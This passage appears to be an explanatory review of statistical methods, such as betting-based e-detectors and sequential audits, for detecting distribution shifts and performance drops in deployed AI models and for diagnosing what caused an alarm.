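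An *e-detector* avoids this by starting a new bet at every observation and, in one version, adding up the capital from all of them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to text and images. False alarms are inevitable over time, so the method limits how often they happen. With exact betting odds, a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 outputs between false alarms. In practice, the odds are estimated from a sample of outputs collected before any change, and 30 outputs were enough in the paper's experiments. The monitor also learns what to look for, because a narrow metric misses unexpected changes and a broad one detects each change more slowly.

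A monitor of live traffic can also raise an alarm when something other than the AI model changes. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists changes in users, prompts and retrieved documents among the possible causes. After an alarm, the developer can send the same fixed set of prompts to the old and new versions to check whether the model itself changed. The developer can also have the judge rescore human-labelled examples to check whether its scoring changed.

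Pope and colleagues' method suits open-ended search in an audit after an update, because the work it requires grows with the number of hypotheses. When each label is expensive, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues' method lets an auditor use earlier results to choose each new test case. One e-process tests the claim that no sizeable group of prompts falls below a performance threshold, and another tests the auditor's claim to have a strategy that will find such a group. These tests sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Rejecting the auditor's claim means that the AI model passed that audit, which is evidence of general robustness only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any failure that existed.
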